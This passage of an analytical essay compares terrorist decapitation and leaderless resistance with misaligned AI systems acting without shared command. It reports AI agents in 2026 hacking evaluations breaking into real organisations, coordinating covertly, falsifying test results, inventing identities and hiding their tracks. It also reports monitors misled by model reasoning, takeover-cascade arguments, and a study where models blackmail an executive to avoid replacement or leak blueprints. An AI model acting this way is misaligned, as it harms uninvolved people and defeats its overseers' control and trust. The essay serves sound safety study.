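The surrenders also had more than one cause. In May 1992, four months before Guzmán's capture, Peru introduced a "repentance law" that offered shorter sentences, immunity or pardons to members who helped the state. The Counter Extremism Project links the surrenders to an amnesty programme, while Freeman links them to Guzmán's call for peace. Both probably contributed, and so did the group's defeats by armed peasant patrols in the countryside.

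Some members fought on under Óscar Ramírez Durand, whom the authorities caught in 1999. The remnant split further, and some of it still attacks police and civilian workers in a remote group of valleys. Jordan, in *Leadership Decapitation*, dates the significant decline in Shining Path's activity to the 1999 arrest and considers the earlier arrests ineffective, but Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, writes that the 1992 capture crippled the group's bid for power. Both could be right, since a group can lose its chance of taking over a country years before its attacks decline.

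### Why Shining Path depended on one man

Freeman argues that leaders can matter to a violent group in two ways, by inspiring members to take risks and by directing operations. As a group grows, writings and rituals usually take over the first role, and commanders or departments take over the second. By 1992, Guzmán had left most local decisions about targets to his regional commanders, but he was still the one who inspired members. His followers worshipped him almost as a god and regarded Shining Path's ideology as his personal creation.

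The authorities then showed Guzmán on television in prison clothes, inside a cage. Ramírez took command but never attracted the same devotion. Price adds in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that Guzmán had prepared no successor because he feared a coup.

Freeman contrasts Shining Path with the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria, which had about eleven leaders in twelve years. The violence in Algeria peaked in 1997, even though the group had lost five of these leaders to death or arrest by the end of January that year. Its members fought for a widely shared version of Islamism that did not depend on any one leader. Outsiders thought Guzmán's ideas were fairly standard Marxism, which makes the contrast less sharp, but the important difference seems to have been that his followers believed the ideas were his.

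According to this theory, killing leaders achieves the least when members don't rely on them for inspiration or direction. A leaderless campaign is the extreme case of this. But Freeman tests the theory on only three groups, and presents them as a check on its plausibility rather than as proof.

### Four studies of decapitation

Researchers who have compared many groups disagree about whether killing or capturing their leaders works. *Rethinking the rolling heads*, in University of Chicago Magazine, describes Jenna Jordan's first study, from 2009. Johnston and Price published theirs in 2012, and Jordan published a book in 2019.

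| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 cases of leaders killed or arrested, 1945–2004 | Whether the group was inactive for the next two years | It was in 17% of cases |
| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008, with 204 cases of top leaders killed or captured | Risk that a group still active will end in a given year | 3.6 to 6.7 times as high after a loss |
| Johnston | 118 attempts on top leaders in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns, 1975–2003 | Outcomes in years when attempts succeeded, compared with years when they failed | Campaign 27 percentage points more likely to end, and government 32 points more likely to win |
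| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 cases of leaders killed or arrested, 1970–2016 | Group survival and activity | No significant effect on survival, and no significant overall decline in activity |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Jordan's 17% is a share of incidents. If a group loses ten leaders and collapses after the tenth, counting incidents gives one success and nine failures, while counting groups gives one group that ended after losing its leaders. In her review of the two 2012 articles, Jordan (2012, *Article Review 15*) notes that about 30% of Price's groups that lost a leader ended within two years. That is nearly twice her own figure for incidents, which uses the same two-year limit.

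The studies also differ in whom they count as a leader. Price and Johnston count only top leaders, while Jordan's first study also counts the level below. Her second has six times as many cases as Price's over a similar period, so many of them must involve deputies or repeated attacks on the same groups. NDU Press (2023) reports 81 incidents for the Palestinian group Hamas alone. Removing a deputy probably does less damage than removing a founder, so a sample with many deputies will tend to show a weaker effect. Jordan objects that governments do target deputies, so a study that leaves them out does not test the actual policy.

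The choice of comparison group matters even more. In Jordan's first study, 70% of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed, according to Wilson Quarterly (2010), a higher share than among those that lost them. But police have little time to catch the leader of a group that falls apart within a year. Short-lived groups are therefore overrepresented among those that kept their leaders, which makes removing leaders look ineffective or even counterproductive.

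Price avoids this problem by comparing groups' risk of ending in each year. In his raw totals, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader were gone by 2008 (71%), compared with 44 of the 76 that had not (58%). That gap is much smaller than the 3.6-fold to 6.7-fold difference in yearly risk, because groups that survive longer have more time to lose a leader.

Price also finds that decapitation has less effect on older groups. His formula multiplies a group's yearly risk of ending by *e*^(2.17 − 0.073*t*), where *t* is the group's age in years. This gives a factor of 8.8 at the start and 4.2 after ten years. Price says that decapitation may have no effect at about twenty years, but the formula still gives a factor of 2.0 at that age and does not fall to 1, which would mean no effect, until about thirty. He presumably means that by twenty years the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

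Jordan objects that when a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, other causes may explain the collapse. This is a fair criticism of a model in which the effect of losing a leader lasts forever. But Price also tried limiting the effect to two years and to one year, and groups that had lost a leader were still more likely to end.

Governments often go after leaders at turning points in a war, so a war that ends after a leader is removed might have ended soon anyway. Johnston therefore compares successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, since the difference between them is often luck. The Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, for example, survived an American attempt to poison him in 1916. Successes and failures occurred in countries with similar wealth, terrain and types of government, though the successes tended to be in more populous countries.

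This is the strongest design of the four, but it may not fully remove the problem. A movement that is already falling apart probably produces more informers, who would make a successful raid more likely, and none of Johnston's variables measures that. His finding that violence falls after a success is also less secure than his findings about how wars end, because it is statistically significant only after he adjusts for region and type of attempt.

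Jordan finds religious groups especially resilient, but Price finds that, after losing a leader, they are almost five times as likely to end as nationalist groups. Overall, the evidence suggests that removing the top leader of a young, centralised group shortens its life. The evidence is much weaker for old organisations with an established bureaucracy.

None of these studies tests leaderless resistance. Price excludes lone attackers such as Kaczynski and McVeigh because he is studying organisations. Johnston doubts that groups become more resilient when they break up into cells, since isolated cells struggle to mount large attacks. Jordan replies that groups that were already decentralised withstand the loss of a leader better than others. These claims are compatible, because a scattered movement can be both less capable and harder to destroy.

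### What happens to restraint

Removing a group's leaders may also change whom it attacks. Max Abrahms and Philip Potter (2015), in *Explaining Terrorism*, found that militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa without centralised leadership were more likely to target civilians. Abrahms and Jochen Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, compared successful and failed attempts to kill militant leaders, both in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in Israel and the Palestinian territories. When the attempts succeeded, the groups shifted their violence from military targets towards civilians.

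Abrahms and Mierau think the most likely explanation is that lower-ranking members, who care less about sparing civilians, gain influence. Leaders often have more reason to worry about public support, whereas a young fighter may want revenge or a reputation. If this is right, killing a leader may end a group sooner but make its remaining attacks worse.

But leaders do not always restrain their followers. In April 1983, Shining Path killed 69 villagers in and around Lucanamarca, and Guzmán later said that the leadership had decided on the massacre. In Algeria, according to Freeman, two leaders of the Armed Islamic Group pushed it towards more indiscriminate killing. The Earth Liberation Front had no leaders, yet the arsons recorded in its name killed nobody. The finding therefore concerns what tends to happen when a group loses its leaders, and it doesn't show that people who never had a leader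 will be more brutal.

### How the Provisional IRA made peace

The Provisional IRA killed about 1,700 people during the conflict in Northern Ireland. Its cells answered to a seven-member Army Council, and its political wing, Sinn Féin, negotiated for it. Freeman credits Gerry Adams, who led Sinn Féin and has always denied belonging to the IRA, with persuading republicans to accept politics alongside violence and eventually instead of it.

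The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, ended it in February 1996 with a bomb in London that killed two people, and restored it in July 1997. The bombing was a serious setback for the talks, but the sequence also gave the British government evidence that the IRA's leaders could stop and restart most of the violence. A lull in a leaderless campaign isn't evidence of such control, because it may only mean that nobody happened to attack that month.

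The leaders did not persuade everyone. Michael McKevitt, who controlled the IRA's weapons stores, opposed the peace process at a secret convention in October 1997. He lost, and left with his supporters to form the Real IRA. After the parties reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998, Sinn Féin delegates voted 331 to 19 in May to let their members sit in the new Northern Ireland Assembly, a large concession for a party that had refused to recognise such a body.

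The agreement's terms helped the leaders keep their members in line. Prisoners would be released early, normally within two years, but only if their organisation maintained a complete ceasefire. The IRA still took years to disarm fully, and an international commission confirmed only in 2005 that it had put its weapons beyond use.

On 15 August 1998, the Real IRA bombed the town of Omagh and killed 29 people, including a woman pregnant with twins. It was the deadliest single attack in Northern Ireland during the conflict, but the Good Friday Agreement survived it. The Provisional IRA was keeping its ceasefire and Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, condemned the bombing, so the British and Irish governments could treat it as the work of a faction outside the agreement. The Real IRA announced a ceasefire that September but resumed its attacks within two years.

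Omagh shows that a leader's control has limits, since members who reject an agreement can leave and take their skills with them. But a splinter group starts with fewer people and less money, and its former comrades have reasons to oppose it. That opposition may have turned violent in October 2000, when gunmen killed Joseph O'Connor, a Real IRA member, in Belfast. The Real IRA blamed the Provisionals, who denied it.

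### How often groups make peace

Seth Jones and Martin Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, examined 648 groups that were active between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered. The other 268 had ended in one of the following ways:

| How the group ended | Share of 268 groups |
|---|---|
| Joined the political process | 43% |
| Police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
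| Achieved its aims | 10% |
| Lost to military force | 7% |

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) seems to give a much lower estimate of how often politics works. Cronin found that only about 18% of groups had negotiated over their main aims. Much of the difference comes from the denominator. The 43% who joined the political process were about 115 groups, which is also 18% of all 648. The two books are therefore closer than their headline figures suggest, though the match is partly a coincidence, because a group can enter politics without formal talks, and talks can fail.

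Groups that make peace tend to differ from those that don't. Jones and Libicki found that a political settlement was more likely when a group had narrow aims, and Cronin found that groups that negotiated tended to be unusually long-lived. A government therefore cannot assume that it could have settled with the other 82%. These datasets also count groups, so they provide little evidence about campaigns by strangers who never formed one.

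### Agreeing terms and enforcing them

A movement's representative in a negotiation needs enough authority to agree to terms on its behalf, and enough control to make members stop fighting, give up their weapons and obey later instructions. The IRA's leaders had enough of both for the agreement to last. Guzmán could still speak to his followers from prison, and many listened, but he had no way to discipline Ramírez. Capture can therefore weaken a leader's ability to enforce a peace just as he becomes willing to offer one.

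A leaderless movement has nobody who can negotiate for its members or order them to stop. The Earth Liberation Front's press officers could explain an arson, but they could not tell a government what would satisfy the arsonists, who had never met to decide. A government could make a concession based on the movement's writings, and some cells might then lose interest. But it would get no promise in return because, as Garfinkel observed, an ideology cannot negotiate. An admired author could appeal for a halt, but nobody could check who had complied or punish those who had not.

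Getting every cell to stop fighting becomes harder as the number of cells grows. Suppose a government makes a public offer to twenty isolated cells, and each has a 90% chance of accepting, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty accept is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and on average two continue fighting. The IRA's leaders did not win over everyone either, but their decision moved most of the organisation at once, and they could put pressure on the rest.

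A state can still make offers to individuals. A lone attacker needs no representative because he can agree to terms and carry them out himself. Kaczynski proposed such a bargain when he offered to stop bombing in return for publication, though he could make promises only for himself. Amnesties such as Peru's repentance law can reach people the police have not identified, and plea deals can win cooperation from those they have caught.

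Such offers are usually worth less to the state when the person is isolated, because someone who knows nobody in the other cells can offer little beyond his own surrender. Peru rewarded Shining Path members who helped it fight the group, and Jacob Ferguson had fellow arsonists to expose when he approached prosecutors in Oregon. Deals with AIs may differ, because one copy of a model can reveal something about the others.

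## The AI systems that entered real networks during tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations, or tried to, during tests of the models' hacking skills. These incidents are probably the closest thing yet to a record of misaligned AIs acting separately. The models were built by rival companies and had no shared command.

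The tests used agents, which are models with tools that let them act on their own over many steps. In this kind of test, an agent usually has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had turned off the filters that block hacking in public versions of the models, to measure everything the models could do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test called ExploitGym. The agents were instructed to use one specified weakness in each target and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

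Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages in an internal service that supplied all the agents with software, and other agents found them. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board.

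About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took passwords and keys, and copied private data and four private code repositories.

These agents were in constant contact, so they were not a leaderless campaign. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and recruiters pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. Probably none of them could have enforced an order, so the group resembled Terrorgram more than the Provisional IRA.

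Wijk and colleagues judge that by working together, the systems reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although the group never found a general way to fool the scoring system.

Working together also made the agents easier to notice. An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, an alarm about unusual network activity led staff to discover that the same service was being used for messages again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI fixed several faults and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response had not yet understood the significance of the messages.

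Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in and a day after a separate alarm, even though the agents were running on its own computers. It went public on 21 July.

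### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company added a fourth case in September. The prompts had set no limits on where to look for the hidden data and had told every model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

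| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's information | Treated the system as part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; in the worst run, deleted a user's account | Recognised a real company but assumed it had permission |
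| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Argued itself back into believing that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

According to Anthropic, the most serious harm in the first three cases came from Opus 4.7, which reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the others happened in April, and Anthropic found it about three months later. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had detected anything. The only quick response was to the malicious package, which the public library hosting it removed within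 an hour.

The isolated Claude runs set off no alarms at Anthropic, while OpenAI's organised agents set off several. This fits the pattern in human groups, where contact between members exposes the group. But the two companies monitored their tests differently, so the comparison is weak evidence that isolation kept the Claude runs from being detected.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It revised that judgement in September after a longer investigation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

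The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took the pieces of information the model had received during the attack and showed them, one at a time and without context, to separate instances of the model. These instances judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

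Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four cases to conceal evidence of what the models had done, but Mythos 5 may not have been candid about its beliefs. When researchers asked whether its actions might do harm, it admitted the possibility in 27% of answers if they described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, though it has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

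### What the British institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found much clearer deception. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

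In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. An alarm about unusual data transfers exposed the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

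Mythos 5 hid its tracks in one setting but did not try to in another, so Anthropic's finding of no concealment applies only to its four cases. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

OpenAI's agents also used deception, mainly against software. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified results, all of them small and obvious tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

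The British figures also suggest how much the models differed. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). But the nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used what it had left. Louis Beam similarly expected militants to follow the example of earlier attackers, though these agents also received accounts and instructions from an earlier one.

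### Why this was not resistance

Members of a leaderless resistance share a cause and an opponent, whereas these models were trying to complete tasks that testers had given them. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The name suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

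Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, also objects to describing the incidents as rebellion. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker). She thinks talk of AIs "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

The models' willingness to quit supports her view. After Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software kept it going. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run, adding an approved way to end a broken task. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A militant who believed in his cause would presumably not stop as soon as he was given a way to quit.

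Mythos 5 also responded to instructions, but the effect faded within a few turns. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to attack stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

The incidents therefore only partly fit the idea of a misaligned AI. OpenAI's agents set out to find a general way to cheat the test, an aim nobody had given them. The Claude models were still looking for the hidden data, but they used methods nobody had intended.

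Mitchell's explanation is incomplete, because the testers had asked for hacking within an exercise, not for fake identities or attacks on uninvolved companies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix, rather than a quirk of one company's training. He said the companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent it but still cannot.

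As in leaderless resistance, models from rival companies did similar things without a shared command and mostly without a shared channel. Beam thought militants needed a common outlook before they would act alike, but the models had no common ideology, and similar training and similar obstacles seem to have been enough. The obstacles may have mattered more than the training, since the tests shared several faults.

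### The same faults in different tests

Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Anthropic's internal research model started looking elsewhere after its target shut down automatically, and Opus 4.7 did so after a long failure to break into its target. At AISI, some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents there also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior.

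All four Anthropic incidents took place in environments built by one contractor, Irregular, and one misunderstanding about internet access gave every model its opportunity. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence than four unrelated cases would be. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* quotes Irregular as saying its own investigation was continuing.

Anthropic puts only part of the blame on the contractor. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. It now asks outside testers to confirm that an environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

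Human loners have no real equivalent to this common cause. Police who caught Kaczynski learned nothing that would have stopped Breivik, whereas Anthropic could remove the opportunity behind all four incidents by correcting one testing arrangement. Sharing one arrangement also makes the danger greater until someone notices the mistake, because every model that goes through the test can reach the outside world.

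The models may also have learned similar habits in training. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model that exploits a loophole in a task can still earn the reward. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such attacks, but not that it caused the real ones. Mythos 5 was one of those eight models, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its biased reasoning.

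### How consistently copies misbehave

Anthropic could put its models in similar situations again to see whether they would repeat what they did, which researchers cannot do with a human attacker. It built simulated hacking tests that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outside organisation's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

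Copies with the same weights therefore behave similarly but not identically. If twenty copies of Mythos 5 faced such a test independently, about 16 would do something severely harmful on average, but all twenty would do so only about 2% of the time (0.82^20). With Opus 5, about six would do so on average, and the chance of at least one harmful copy would be above 99.9%. On these figures, a developer should expect some copies of even the less harmful model to cause harm, but a plan that needed every copy to act would usually fail.

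The percentages don't estimate how often the models would attack real companies. The software that ran the simulations was meant to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model also believed, correctly this time, that its surroundings were fake in some way. The runs did not all follow the same script, so some of the variation between copies may come from differences in the tests.

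Replays also undermined a reason for cautious optimism that Anthropic had cited in its July disclosure, which was that the internal research model had decided to stop. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If Anthropic had seen only the original run, as investigators do with a human attacker, it would have mistaken an unusual outcome for the model's normal behaviour.

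The four Opus 4.7 runs are the clearest real example of copies converging on a target. The runs were separate, but all four attacked the same company because the fictional target's name led them to it. Laboratory studies can better separate the effect of being alike from the effect of facing the same situation.

### Searching the transcripts

Lone attackers often leak their plans to people around them, but investigators depend on somebody reporting it. Anthropic had stored transcripts of its tests, including the reasoning the models wrote down during them. Early in its attack, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. Nobody read this at the time. But on 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had found the first three incidents.

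That search missed the January incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find relevant runs overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

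The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has missed another case of this kind in its records. But Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, and their reasoning can mislead it. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the written reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, however, since the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had described the harm in words.

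Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem with OpenAI's transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Similarity between models may therefore help a misaligned AI escape detection, because the reviewing model may find the same excuses convincing even if the two never communicate.

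## Whether AI systems without contact would act alike

Louis Beam's premise that a shared outlook can replace orders may fit AI models better than people. Copies of a model have identical weights, and rival developers train their models on much of the same internet text.

### Ten successes out of twenty

Suppose twenty misaligned AIs each attempt something harmful with a 5% chance of success, and a catastrophe requires at least ten successes. The average number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are correlated. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is the sum of C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20 − *k*) for *k* from 10 to 20, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* AIs out of twenty. That is about 1 in 90 million. If all twenty succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%, more than four million times as high.

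The AIs could also belong to several groups, for example if they come from different developers. In the table, the members of a group succeed or fail together, and the groups are independent.

| How the AIs are linked | Chance of at least ten successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent AIs | About 1 in 90 million | 64% |
| Ten pairs | About 1 in 16,000 | 40% |
| Four groups of five | 1.4% | 19% |
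| Two groups of ten | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| One group of twenty | 5% | 5% |

Two groups of ten are more dangerous than one group of twenty, because either group is large enough to cause the catastrophe alone. No arrangement can raise the chance of catastrophe above 10%, since ten successes in more than a tenth of cases would bring the average number of successes above one.

If a single success is enough to do serious harm, people are safer when the AIs act alike. When each of twenty AIs has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% if they act independently and 5% if they all succeed or fail together.

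Real AIs probably won't always succeed or fail together, but a much weaker correlation can have much of the same effect. Suppose there are 20 AIs, and a 1 in 20 chance that some shared condition, such as a war, raises each one's chance of success to 50%. Otherwise each has a chance of about 2.6%, which keeps the average at 5%. Whether or not the condition occurs, the AIs then succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least ten successes is about 2.9%, compared with 5% if they always succeeded or failed together.

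### Arguments about takeover without a common plan

Some writers on AI risk argue that AIs might overpower humanity through sheer numbers, even if none was much cleverer than a person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer with a model of roughly human ability could run an enormous number of copies. This is a good reason to fear AIs that coordinate with each other. But the argument assumes coordination without explaining how scattered AIs would achieve it, and members of a leaderless campaign find coordination difficult.

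In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes one way AIs could act together without a leader. He imagines a world in which AIs run factories, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. An AI that misbehaves alone achieves little there, because other AIs stop it or alert people, so joining a takeover makes sense only for an AI that expects the others to join too.

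As in a human revolt, there are then two stable outcomes. Either all the AIs behave because a lone rebel would lose, or they all rebel because nobody is left to stop them. Christiano thinks a war or another shock could move them from good behaviour to revolt. A cascade could do the same, if early misbehaviour makes human control look weaker and draws in more AIs. The AIs could tell each other when to revolt, but a cascade requires only that they can see what is happening. He considers such outcomes plausible, with probabilities in the tens of percent.

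Good behaviour beforehand would be weak evidence of safety in this scenario. Christiano notes that when developers punish small acts of misbehaviour, a model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only misbehaviour that is too small to succeed. He does not know which one the model would learn.

Sociologists have modelled riots in a similar way. Suppose one of twenty AIs will act regardless of the others, another will act once it has seen one act, another once it has seen two, and so on up to nineteen. All twenty end up acting. But if the AI that was waiting for one instead waits for two, the cascade stops after the first AI. McVeigh hoped to start a cascade, but it seems that no one was ready to act after seeing only him do so.

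Copies of one model would probably all wait for about the same number of others to act before acting themselves, so a cascade could not spread gradually from the boldest to the most cautious. Either none would act or most would act at once. This is an inference from a very simple model of cascades, and random variation between copies would make the outcome less all-or-nothing.

Copies of a model might also start acting harmfully at the same time without observing each other. A harmful tendency could go undetected by both the developer and the model itself because no test has triggered it. If a major news event triggered it, many copies that received the news could change at about the same time. This would require a common source of news but no command or contact between AIs, which is close to what Beam had in mind. Alternatively, one copy might reason for longer than it ever did in testing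 and reach a new conclusion about its values. The others would then have to learn of the conclusion from that copy or reach it themselves.

The argument about news is speculative. Copies behaved similarly but not identically in Anthropic's replays of the 2026 incidents, so a shared event would more likely affect a large fraction of copies than all of them.

Others expect AIs to fight each other. If every AI wants to arrange the whole world in its own way, each has as much reason to fear rival AIs as to fear people, and even an updated version of itself may have different aims. This rivalry affects when an AI would attack. If an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today and would then face its rivals on equal terms, its overall chance of winning is 1% divided by the number of contenders.

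If a misaligned AI's chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of contenders grows by half, its overall chance of winning rises from 1% to about 4.2% in five years, so it should wait. If its chance against humanity grows by half each year while the number of contenders doubles, its overall chance falls to about 0.24%, so it should attack immediately, however poor the odds. AIs in the second situation would make many weak, early attacks, which would give people plenty of warning.

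This argument assumes that no AI commands the others. The AIs can communicate, but their alliances fail because each member gains by betraying the rest first. Such failures seem more likely among AIs from different developers than among copies of one model, since copies that expect to make the same choice have less reason to fear betrayal. Fighting between AIs would not necessarily save anyone either, since Spanish conquistadors fought each other while they were conquering Mexico and Peru.

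### Sixteen models and one dilemma

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models from rival developers would separately do the same wrong thing. Researchers gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the main version, they told each model to promote American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning this aim and would replace the model that day with one that had opposite goals. They also showed that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the researchers wrote the emails to make honest alternatives look hopeless.

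Each model faced the dilemma 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in only 15%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did.

The researchers also varied the reasons for misbehaving. In a second scenario, the model could leak a defence contractor's blueprints to a rival company that shared the model's goals. The sum of the 16 models' rates is the number that would misbehave, on average, if one copy of each faced the situation.

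| What the model faced | Harmful act | Average number out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No threat and no conflict of goals | Blackmail | 0 |
| Replacement by a model with the same goals | Blackmail | 5.3 |
| Replacement by a model with opposite goals | Blackmail | 10.0 |
| Conflict of goals without replacement | Leaking blueprints | 9.6 |

These models had no contact with each other, yet changing the situation raised the average from zero to ten. A shared condition, like the one in the twenty-AI example, can therefore link the behaviour of separate AIs.

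The results give less support to the idea that the models share an outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed in 79% of runs but leaked the blueprints in only 17%, while the Chinese model Qwen3-235B blackmailed in 9% and leaked them in 76%. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed when its replacement had the same goals. Different models reacted to different pressures, so which models misbehaved in one situation would poorly predict which would misbehave in another.

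The design also made the models look more alike than they might be in practice. Researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios until two Claude models misbehaved in them, and deliberately gave the models one obvious harmful way out, so a model that was going to misbehave had few other ways to do it. With more options, models with the same motive might act quite differently, and their actions might not combine to have any larger effect.

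Another experiment suggests that a shared belief could change the behaviour of many copies. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If evidence convinced many copies at once that they were no longer in a test, they might all start behaving worse at the same time. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and Anthropic draws no firm conclusion from the comparison.

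### Newer models

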